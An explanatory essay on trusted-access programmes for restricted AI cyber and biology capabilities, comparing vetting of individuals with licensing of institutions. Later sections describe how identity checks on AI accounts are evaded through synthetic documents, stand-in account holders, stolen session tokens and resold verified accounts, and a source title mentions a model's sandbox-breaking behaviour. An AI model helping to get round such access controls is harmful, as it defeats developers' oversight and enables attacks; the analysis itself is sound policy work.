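# Granting restricted AI capabilities to vetted individuals or to accountable institutions

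## Restricted AI capabilities and the choice of whom to vet

The strongest AI models can find flaws in software, write working attacks on them, and do parts of a research biologist's job. Their developers sell most of these models' abilities to anyone with an account, but reserve some for users they have vetted through a *trusted-access programme*. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, both run such programmes as of December 2026. The designers of a programme must decide whether to vet the person using the model, the organisation that employs that person, or both. That choice affects, among other things, who loses access after misuse and which legitimate users never get in.

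### One model, two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Safeguards* are the classifiers, refusals and monitoring that block or flag dangerous requests. A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests to the main model for signs of misuse.

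When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a weaker model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity queries and Claude Opus 5 answers flagged biology queries. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists exploit generation, most biology research and penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points) among the blocked tasks. A Mythos user gets the stronger model's own answer within the limits of their approval, which can differ by field. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it lifted the cyber safeguards for a group of cyber defenders and planned a separate scheme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

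The abilities behind these blocks are *dual-use capabilities*, which serve both defence or research and attack. The usual cyber example is writing an exploit, meaning code that uses a software flaw to break in. Defenders write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing now, but intruders can use the same code to get inside. Anthropic's June announcement gives a biological example involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The company tested whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models did this better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting, so the result concerns one step of a long process.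 Developers had already begun to act on weaker evidence. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

A classifier works mainly from what a user types, and a defender and an attacker can type the same thing. A developer that relies on classifiers alone must then either block both or serve both. It can still make its classifiers more precise, as Anthropic has. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 then produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with the larger drop in cybersecurity.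 These are the company's own counts, and they cover all blocks, justified or not. They suggest that the group of people who need vetting changes every few months, since a biologist whom the safeguards stopped in June may have no reason to apply in December. But no refinement of this sort can separate identical requests from two different people, so to tell them apart the developer has to know something about who they are.

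*Know-your-customer checks*, a term from banking, are how a business confirms who a customer is before dealing with them. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the rulebook of its scheme for security professionals, an individual supplies a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. Both also describe their security work, because a passport is evidence of who someone is but not of whether they are fit to have access.

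After approval, the developer's main source of information is *data retention*, which means keeping prompts and responses for a period to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets the default at 30 days. According to the June announcement, some attacks run across many requests, and the company needs the record to recognise them. Anthropic is preparing an arrangement under which automated monitoring runs on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers who already have zero data retention may keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has no month of transcripts to review for those customers, so detecting misuse depends more on how well they monitor their own staff.

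### From structured access to trusted access

The idea of controlling use at a distance predates these models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) objected that debate had focused mostly on which research outputs developers should publish and which they should withhold. He pointed out that an AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and give others limited use of the tool. Publishing the file is irrevocable, and whoever receives it can pass it on. A developer also can't publish just enough of it for good uses only, because users will know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. With hosted access, the developer can monitor use, change the rules and cut people off.

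Shevlane divided controls on use into software-level controls, which are built into the AI system, and procedural controls, which govern who gets access and for what purpose. A developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis, for example, could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. In these terms, Fable's classifiers are software-level controls and the application for Mythos is a procedural one. Shevlane also took seriously the complaint that such controls concentrate power in developers with commercial interests. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access, though this is more a possible remedy than an existing one.

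In 2025 *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed *differential access*, which means shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. IAPS's memo *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, distribute medium-risk ones to chosen defenders, and deny the most dangerous to all but a select few. The criteria for choosing defenders are how securely they can handle the capability and how much the wider world depends on them. The memo's candidates range from infrastructure operators and cloud providers to security researchers. The criteria seem to fit infrastructure operators better than lone researchers, because it is obvious why a power company matters, while a researcher's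 importance may depend on a flaw she has not found yet.

The first programmes followed in 2026. In April Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. The public version, Fable 5, came in June, less than three months after the restricted one (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). OpenAI has its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and a blogger who enrolled in it describes Anthropic's as similar (Liu, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). Vetting thus began as a substitute for safeguards that did not yet exist, but it now mostly serves people whose legitimate work the new safeguards interrupt.

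### Four questions inside one approval

The *unit of vetting* is the party whose identity and fitness the developer checks before granting access. Under *individual vetting*, that party is the named person who will have access. Under *institutional licensing*, it is an organisation, which then chooses and supervises its own users. *Joint vetting* requires the organisation to qualify and also to name its users, have them checked or keep to a maximum number of them.

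Anthropic's own descriptions of who gets access vary. The system card for Mythos 5.1, the model's technical report, limits direct access to "vetted individuals and organizations" (Anthropic (2026)). The product page for Mythos 5.2 describes access as open to vetted organisations in one place and to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists in another. The rules of the Cyber Verification Program admit individuals to the lowest of its three tiers, which includes Mythos 5.2. This is probably just loose drafting, but an outsider who reads that a model is open to "vetted users" cannot tell who was vetted.

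The word "approval" is similarly imprecise because it doesn't distinguish between who applies, who uses the model, who supervises its use, and who is accountable for misuse. The *accountable party* is whoever bears the consequences of misuse, in law, by contract or through loss of access. Approval could go, for example, to a freelance tester who finds software flaws and collects bounties from companies, or to a hospital with a security team of six.

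| | Freelance tester | Hospital security team |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | The tester | An administrator, on the hospital's behalf |
| Who uses the model? | The tester | Six analysts |
| Who supervises the use? | Nobody on the spot; the developer, through its monitoring | The head of security, and the developer through its monitoring |
| Who pays if it goes wrong? | The tester, as far as her means go | The hospital, which loses access and may face claims; perhaps also the analyst, who may face dismissal or prosecution |

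When the freelancer works for herself, she is both the user and the party responsible for almost everything, so it hardly matters which of the two the developer meant to vet. When she takes on a client, the client owns the systems, permits the test and suffers any outage she causes, but may never see her prompts. Under Anthropic's rules, her approval covers independent bug hunting, while work for customers needs a separate approval. A client or employer could also act as her *sponsor*, an organisation that vouches for a person and answers for that person's use, which would change who is accountable even though she would still be the user.

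For an organisation such as the hospital, Anthropic wants a single application and tells other users not to apply separately, since administrators can "designate seats" themselves, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A *seat* is one user's place under an organisation's grant of access. From the first day, therefore, the developer has examined the hospital and the administrator who applied, and it relies on the hospital's judgement about the analysts. An analyst may turn out to be an *insider*, a person with authorised access who misuses it. An analyst may also lend a login to a friend, which is *diversion*, the passing of a controlled item or capability to someone who was not approved for it. A freelancer can do either too, but she has no colleagues who might notice. If the hospital relies on an outside testing firm, Anthropic tells that firm to apply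 for itself.

There is some evidence that programmes specify who can apply but neglect who is liable. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten schemes that give academics access to advanced AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but between five and seven did not address liability for the use or for people whom the awardee adds later. The count is a range because two AI-assisted readings of the same documents differed over whether a duty to administer an account amounts to liability for what happens on it. Both readings are reasonable, so a contract should settle the question. The count is only suggestive for trusted access, because most of the ten schemes provide credits or seats rather than restricted capabilities, although Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists is among them.

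Lavinda also followed one case from the inside, as the lead researcher on an award of 25 seats for a scientific team that included supervised students. University policy required her to consult the IT department even about free AI tools. Eighteen days after she did so, she had received only an automated ticket. The provider had already awarded the access, but nobody at the university had yet said whether the team could use it, or on what conditions. A single case is weak evidence, but it shows how an organisation can pass a developer's check before anyone inside it has taken charge of supervision.

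*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allow access to the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. This would help an investigator find that party, but whether the party could have prevented the misuse or can pay for the damage depends on whether an individual or an institution was vetted.

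### Five tests

Five tests allow a comparison of individual vetting, institutional licensing and joint vetting.

1. **What can the developer check?** Organisations leave registrations, audits and certificates behind them. A person has identity documents and perhaps a record of published work. What matters in both cases is how well the evidence predicts misuse, and a perfectly verified identity may predict it badly.
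2. **Who can watch?** The developer may see the prompts but often cannot tell whether the owner of the target system agreed to the test. An employer can find that out, and may never read the prompts.
3. **Who can be punished?** Loss of access hurts those who depend on it, and damages hurt those with assets. A sanction on the hospital also falls on the five analysts who did nothing wrong.
4. **How many legitimate users does the scheme lose?** Averages mislead here. At its launch in June, Fable 5's safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions, which sounds mild, but most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model. For a working biologist the restriction was close to total. Rules on who may apply can do the same to freelancers or small clinics while the overall approval rate looks healthy.
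5. **How well does the scheme scale?** One expansion of Project Glasswing added approximately 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, a number that a developer can review file by file. It could hardly give the same attention to every bug hunter with a laptop. Licensing institutions saves the developer that work, since one application can cover many seats, but somebody at each institution then has to do the choosing.

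## Vetting the individual user

A developer that vets an individual can approve her without knowing who employs her or whether anyone does. Approval depends on at least four checks, covering her identity, record, competence and purpose. A good result on one check is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

### Four checks on a person

The identity check, which uses a photo ID and a selfie, can show that the applicant exists and is who she says she is, but not what she intends to do or who will be using the account next month.

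A record check looks for past misconduct, such as criminal convictions, entries on sanctions lists or earlier bans from the developer's own services. It is much less thorough than a government investigation for a security clearance. It can't distinguish someone who has never done anything wrong from someone who has never been caught, and a 22-year-old may have almost no record to check.

To check competence, a developer can ask for professional certificates, published research or a list of software flaws that the applicant found and the vendors confirmed. These credentials are decent evidence that the applicant can run a test without crashing a client's systems, but they are no evidence of honesty, since an experienced criminal would probably have better ones than an honest beginner.

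The developer most wants to know the applicant's purpose, but this is where the evidence is weakest. The applicant describes her work, but the developer has only her word for it. She may also produce a contract or a letter in which a system's owner permits a test, but even a genuine contract covers only one job, and her access outlasts it. Her later requests may not show her purpose either. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched OpenAI's scheme for security work, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", and the developer cannot see whose code it is.

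### From a pilot to Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had found that blocks meant to stop attackers also hindered good-faith work, so it offered to relax them for people it could identify. An automated system checked individuals' identities. Researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme. The usual bans on data theft, malware and unauthorised testing still applied to everyone.

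In April OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals could verify their own identity, while enterprises could request access for a team. OpenAI also added tiers for users willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. Those in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused fewer security requests and could help analyse compiled software without the source code. Because this model was more permissive, OpenAI first offered it to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

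Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift of emphasis from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI defended the shift partly on grounds of fairness. It did not want to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it preferred clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, which it could increasingly automate. A rule that a machine applies to everyone does leave less room for favouritism than a committee does. But identity works as an objective criterion because it is easy to check, while deciding whether an applicant can be trusted takes judgement. OpenAI also mentions further "trust signals" and signals of intent, and the case for its approach depends a good deal on how informative those are.

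Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that by June the programme had a new partner scheme, which let security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products and services they sell. In August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed system-level filters from general-purpose models for authorised defensive work. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, gave access to models OpenAI had trained specifically for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

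The tiers differed greatly on the most sensitive tasks, and Blue gave almost no extra help to someone who needed a working exploit. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for things like chains of exploits or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model. Even with Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol refused a sample request for a macOS tool that decrypts a browser's cookies without triggering the system's password prompts, because the model is trained to decline such requests whether or not a filter also blocks them. The measure covers only advanced requests, so it probably understates how much Blue helps with everyday work such as code review and malware analysis.

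Organisations apply by a separate route. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it, and the organisation then turns on access for chosen users or projects. As of August, the participant terms on OpenAI's enterprise form allow the customer to give access only to its own personnel with a valid need. The customer may not share or sell the access without OpenAI's written consent, and it is responsible for all activity under its approved credentials. False information on the form is a material breach. If use that violates the terms leads to a third-party claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This route still includes some individual vetting, because the person who submits the form must pass a government ID check, but that person may never use the model.

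### What an individual can obtain today

In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. According to its help page at the end of November, individuals can still apply for Blue, but Red is now available only to approved businesses and enterprises. A few individuals may hold Red as an exception, but nobody can apply for an exception.

| Model | Individual approved for Blue | Organisation approved for Red |
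|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

An individual therefore gets fewer refusals on older or smaller models, but the same treatment as the general public on the newest ones. Even within the Blue tier, access depends on the employer. An analyst whose firm has Red approval but enables her only for Blue gets fewer refusals on the three models in the table's second row, while a freelancer with Blue does not, regardless of skill.

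OpenAI doesn't explain on that page why it closed Red to individual applicants, but the models behind it have become more dangerous. The clearest case is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. By the company's own figures, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports, the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates its cyber capability as Critical, a step above the previous cyber model's High rating. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. So the developer that has argued hardest for verifying individuals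 now relies on organisations for its most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's scheme similarly confines individual applicants to its lowest tier.

To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass the identity check and secure the account. OpenAI has tightened the account security requirement in steps. From June, individual members who used its most permissive models had to turn on a setting that disables passwords and codes sent by text message, while organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in resists phishing, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. In July the company announced that individuals would also need a hardware-backed passkey from September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's instructions now specify a physical security key, a small device that stores a sign-in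 credential that can't be copied to another device, and gave existing members until 1 October to comply.

These sensible precautions do more to protect the account from strangers than to test its owner. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities and intended work, and says it weighs both, but the steps it publishes for individuals mainly cover identity and account security.

### A small number of bad applicants

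Suppose 20,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them are malicious. Screening that catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest would stop 16 malicious applicants and admit 4. It would also turn away 999 honest people, so fewer than one in sixty of the 1,015 people rejected would be malicious.

Older forms of screening involve the same arithmetic. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council report, calculates how a lie detector would perform in a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, with the test set first to catch most spies and then to clear most innocent employees. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

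| | Illustrative AI programme | Polygraph set to catch most spies | Polygraph set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious people among them | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Malicious people caught | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Malicious people missed | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Honest people flagged | 999 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Honest people flagged for each malicious one caught | About 62 | About 200 | About 20 |

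The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees. This alone doesn't show that a developer should conclude the same about vetting individuals. In the illustration, screening still lowers the share of malicious people among those with access from one in 1,000 to about one in 4,700. A wrong rejection also does less harm here, since the applicant keeps the public version of the model, whereas a federal employee who fails a polygraph may lose a career. Whether the screening justifies 999 wrong rejections depends on how much damage the 16 malicious applicants it stopped would have done, and on how many of the 999 would have found flaws that now go unfixed. Reasonable people will estimate both very differently.

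The illustration favors the screener by assuming that each malicious applicant tries only once. If applicants can return under new names, and each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance of getting in within three attempts is about 49%. Nearly ten of the 20 would then get in, instead of four. Honest people can also reapply, but only under one identity. A developer can counter repeat attempts by linking those that share a face or a device, but this may increase false rejections because honest people share devices too.

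Daybreak's real error rates may be higher or lower than these, as OpenAI's help pages give neither an approval rate nor an error rate. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, the company removed access from some individual Blue accounts after a technical fault in the verification process affected them, and invited their owners to apply again. Some honest users presumably lost access as a result. OpenAI may offer another attempt to an applicant who fails verification, but support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it, so the 999 would have little idea what to correct.

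### The argument for vetting persons

If individual vetting performs so unevenly, why do it at all? The best argument for it has three premises:

1. The skill that makes access worthwhile belongs to persons.
2. Much security work takes place outside firms.
3. Responsibility for misuse is personal.

It would follow that a developer should grant access to persons, whoever employs them.

Skill clearly belongs to individuals. A researcher who leaves her firm takes her ability with her, and the firm's registration number never showed which of its staff could read an exploit. This is a reason to check each person's competence, which even a thorough identity check does not do. But a developer attaches its approval to an account, which the researcher could sell. The buyer would get her access without her skill, and may need little skill anyway because the model supplies much of it.

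The claim about work outside firms seems the strongest of the three. Freelancers hunt for bugs, and volunteers maintain software that large companies depend on. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning scheme had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that access through verified corporate accounts protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while independent maintainers must deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* may help with the cost, since it commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. But a maintainer who works alone would still have no organisation through which to apply for Red.

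However, testers who need an individual route because they have no employer also have no supervisor, which makes the route risky. OpenAI's monitoring is only a partial substitute. A sponsor, such as an open-source foundation, could fill some of that gap by vouching for its maintainers and confirming which projects they work on. That would be a step towards joint vetting, but it wouldn't help people whom no foundation knows.

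Vetting individuals also assumes that responsibility is personal. In principle this looks right, since the person who typed a request should answer for it. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, OpenAI's general terms forbid account sharing and hold the user responsible for misuse even when a third party gets into the account. Daybreak's own rules separately forbid sharing or selling access. Such rules formally assign blame, but they assign it to the right person only if the person named on the account is the one using it, and there are several ways that can fail to be true.

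### When the account holder is someone else

No case of someone selling or lending an individually vetted Daybreak account appears to be public, but there is evidence of people getting around identity checks on AI accounts more generally. In November, Antipov (2026) reported in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (in Russian) that Chinese sellers were getting past the identity check on Anthropic's Claude with synthetic documents and stand-in account holders. Most of their buyers presumably want an ordinary account, but the method would work just as well for buyers who want to attack someone.

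A stand-in is the harder of the two to catch because the person is real, the document is genuine, and the face matches it. The check correctly identifies the applicant, but the developer wrongly concludes that the applicant is the person who will use the model. Better document scanners cannot fix this. Banks face the same trade in verified accounts. FinTech Global's *Inside the verified account economy* (2025) describes how investigators from Resistant AI, a fraud-detection firm, set out to test whether they could buy a bank account that had already passed its identity checks.

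Fake identities are also cheap. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities that can pass know-your-customer checks sell for as little as $200 on dark-web markets. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes OnlyFake, a site that let anyone generate realistic identity documents with AI and that attracted North Korean interest. At such prices, almost anybody could afford the repeated attempts in the illustration above, although the price of an identity doesn't show how often it gets past a particular company's checks.

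A thief can avoid vetting by taking over an account that has already passed it. After someone signs in, the service gives their browser or app a *session token*, a piece of data showing that the login was completed. Anyone who copies the token before it expires can use the session without the password or the second sign-in step, as Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* explains. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) draws on research at Okta, a company that sells login systems, to describe a trade in hijacked AI accounts.

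*Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026), a German-language summary of Okta's study, gives a better idea of the scale of that trade. Okta analysed a data set posted on Telegram that came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of tokens that still worked. Many were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so they are not a count of stolen AI accounts, let alone vetted ones. Resellers were offering AI access at discounts of as much as 70 to 90%, which suggests that their customers mostly want cheap computing. But a thief who happened to steal a vetted account could charge much more for it.

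Hardware keys prevent some theft and resale of accounts. A thief with a stolen password can't sign in without the key, and a seller can't transfer access just by emailing a login. But the seller can mail the key to the buyer or sign in on the buyer's behalf, and a key that protects the login doesn't by itself protect a token issued afterwards. In all of these cases, the developer would see harmful activity from a verified account. The developer could close the account, but the person misusing it would lose only what they paid. If the account holder did the damage herself, she may be unable to pay for it.

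Even when the right person holds the account, her circumstances or conduct can change after approval. She may fall into debt, come under pressure from a criminal group, or keep testing a client's systems after the contract has ended. An employer might notice some of this. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if she turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key registered, and it can easily check both because they are settings on its own service. It cannot tell that a client's permission has ended unless she reports it or her requests reveal it.

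## Licensing the institution

Institutional licensing relies on what an organisation knows about its own people. The developer checks the organisation and leaves it to pick and supervise the users.

The developer has to establish that the organisation exists, what it wants the model for, how it governs its staff and how well it protects its systems. A registration number is strong evidence that the organisation exists. Purpose is easier to judge than in an individual's case, because most organisations have products, papers or clients that the developer can check. At a minimum, somebody in the organisation must decide who gets a seat and be able to revoke it. Security matters more than it does for a single account, because an intruder may gain access to many seats. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some recent attempts at misuse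 involved stolen enterprise credentials, which are hard to detect unless somebody monitors the traffic for abnormal behaviour.

### How radiation safety committees approve users

American hospitals and universities have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. To use radioactive material for treating cancers or tracing molecules, they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state agency that has taken over its role. An ordinary licence typically names the people who may use the material, so the institution must go back to the regulator to add someone. A *broad scope* licence lets an experienced institution approve users itself.

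Part 33 of the Commission's regulations sets out three types of license. Type A gives the institution the most freedom, and its own radiation safety committee approves each user. The committee must include the radiation safety officer, a representative of management and people with experience of handling radioactive material safely. The institution must review the facilities, the user's training and the proposed procedures before work starts. Under Type B the radiation safety officer approves users, and under Type C users must have a relevant degree or its equivalent and at least 40 hours of training and experience. A biologist who wants to label DNA with radioactive phosphorus at a Type A university therefore applies to the university's committee, and the Commission may never learn who she is.

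Even when the applicant is a famous university, the regulator examines the committee and its procedures before issuing the licence, and it can inspect and fine the institution afterwards. If an AI developer lets an administrator hand out seats without asking how she chooses who gets them, it gives her employer the freedom of a Type A licence without the committee that justifies that freedom.

Radioactive material is also easier to supervise than an AI model, because a safety officer can count vials and measure contamination, while someone supervising a model has only the logs of what people asked it. Even so, for the most dangerous quantities, the Commission requires the institution to take a worker's fingerprints and obtain an FBI criminal-history check before giving her unescorted access. The institution still decides for itself whether she is trustworthy.

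### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing began in April with roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic added about 150 in June. The company said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many companies and nonprofits whose software others depend on.

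An organisation's importance is a good reason to help it, but poor evidence that it can control its staff. Anthropic did require each new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access. It didn't describe them in the announcement, so outsiders cannot judge whether they covered the choice of users or only computer security.

Glasswing is in a much stronger position on the question of purpose. A partner that scans its own software needs nobody else's permission and can fix the flaws it finds, while a freelancer who finds the same flaw has to persuade the owner to act. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October, though this count may include less serious ones. Neither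 figure measures whether anyone at a partner misused the model.

Finding flaws also turned out to be easier than verifying, disclosing and patching them, which Anthropic identified as the bottleneck. When Anthropic (2026) later launched its Cyber Mission, a wider effort to support defenders, it conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Licensing organisations that are able to fix their code doesn't ensure that they will fix it quickly.

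In June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than it could choose by hand. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program in October. Security teams now apply for whichever of three tiers suits their work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

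### Biology programmes

OpenAI is more explicit about what it wants from an institution. *Request access* offers eligible institutions a research preview of GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's reasoning model for life-science research. An applicant should be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit. It also needs procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a designated person accountable for safety and oversight. Only people with an approved need may have access, and each should get only as much as their work requires (*least privilege*). The institution must withdraw access promptly when that need ends.

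These conditions are close to those of a broad scope licence, but with one accountable person instead of a committee, so OpenAI knows whom to call after an incident. However, that person may also run the laboratory that wants the model, and then nobody independent reviews her choice of users. As with Daybreak, OpenAI checks the ID of whoever submits the form but mentions no such check on the people who will use the model.

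OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a programme for groups that build defences against epidemics and biological attacks, along with access for selected US government and allied partners. OpenAI offers to "sponsor" the builders' access, which seems to mean paying for it rather than vouching for them. The early partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that builds screening for synthetic DNA orders; Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory; and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. Qualified applicants anywhere in the world can apply. A single checklist is unlikely to fit such varied organisations, so OpenAI probably relies a good deal on judgement and reputation.

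OpenAI's other routes for biologists also go through organisations. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions with service agreements a less restricted version of its services. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards create a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers. For its mainline models, OpenAI asks applicants for more information about their organisation and intended uses, to tell "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no scientific need. That phrase conflates good governance with good intentions, though an organisation can have either without the other.

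Anthropic's counterpart is its Life Sciences Verification Program, which is meant to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards but conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. That month it was working on the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, but it did not describe the checks they had passed.

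Anthropic was more specific about a separate offer of 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, which gives biologists and chemists only its Opus-class models. Lab heads at academic or nonprofit institutions verify themselves and then add their researchers. If Anthropic used the same design for Mythos, individual lab heads, rather than their institutions, would in practice choose the users.

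### The argument of *Know Your Scientist*

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make a detailed case for relying on institutions to vet users of biological design tools, AI systems that predict or generate proteins and genomes. Their proposal borrows from the checks that banks run on customers. They argue, roughly, that developers can't reliably tell dangerous outputs from harmless ones, so developers should ask who the user is. They add that research institutions already vet their staff, and that the threat of losing access would make them vet well.

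The premise about outputs depends on how little anyone can predict from a biological sequence. Software can compare a new sequence with those of known pathogens, but a novel design may resemble none of them, and nobody can yet predict reliably whether it would cause disease. The premise seems right for design tools but applies less well to general models such as Claude, whose users mostly write in ordinary language. A classifier can often detect that a question concerns virology, even if it can't determine why someone is asking. In either case, the premise supports vetting users but doesn't establish who should vet them.

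One reason to license institutions is that they already hire, train and supervise researchers, and many have biosafety committees and ethics boards, as Feldman and colleagues point out. Most designs also need testing in a laboratory before they have any practical effect, so most legitimate users already belong to an institution or collaborate with one.

Biosafety committees, however, mainly review experiments and do not investigate the motives of the people who run them. Institutions supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must register one if they do research with recombinant or synthetic DNA. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), a proposed policy would extend the rules to other biohazards, including natural pathogens. Each institution would also have to submit a written assurance of compliance for NIH's approval every four years. NIH's *Request for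 Comment* (2026) lists a stronger role for the committees among the agency's aims. But the draft covers research in laboratory settings, so a committee might never review the work of someone who only designs proteins on a computer.

The premise about incentives is the most doubtful. Suppose a university spends $100 checking each of its 200 users, or $20,000 in all. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the university can expect 0.2 malicious users, and checks that catch 80% of them would prevent an expected 0.16 cases of misuse. If the developer would have detected half of those cases and banned the university, the checks prevent an expected 0.08 bans. For a university that cares only about keeping access, the spending is worthwhile only if a ban would cost it more than $250,000 ($20,000 ÷ 0.08).

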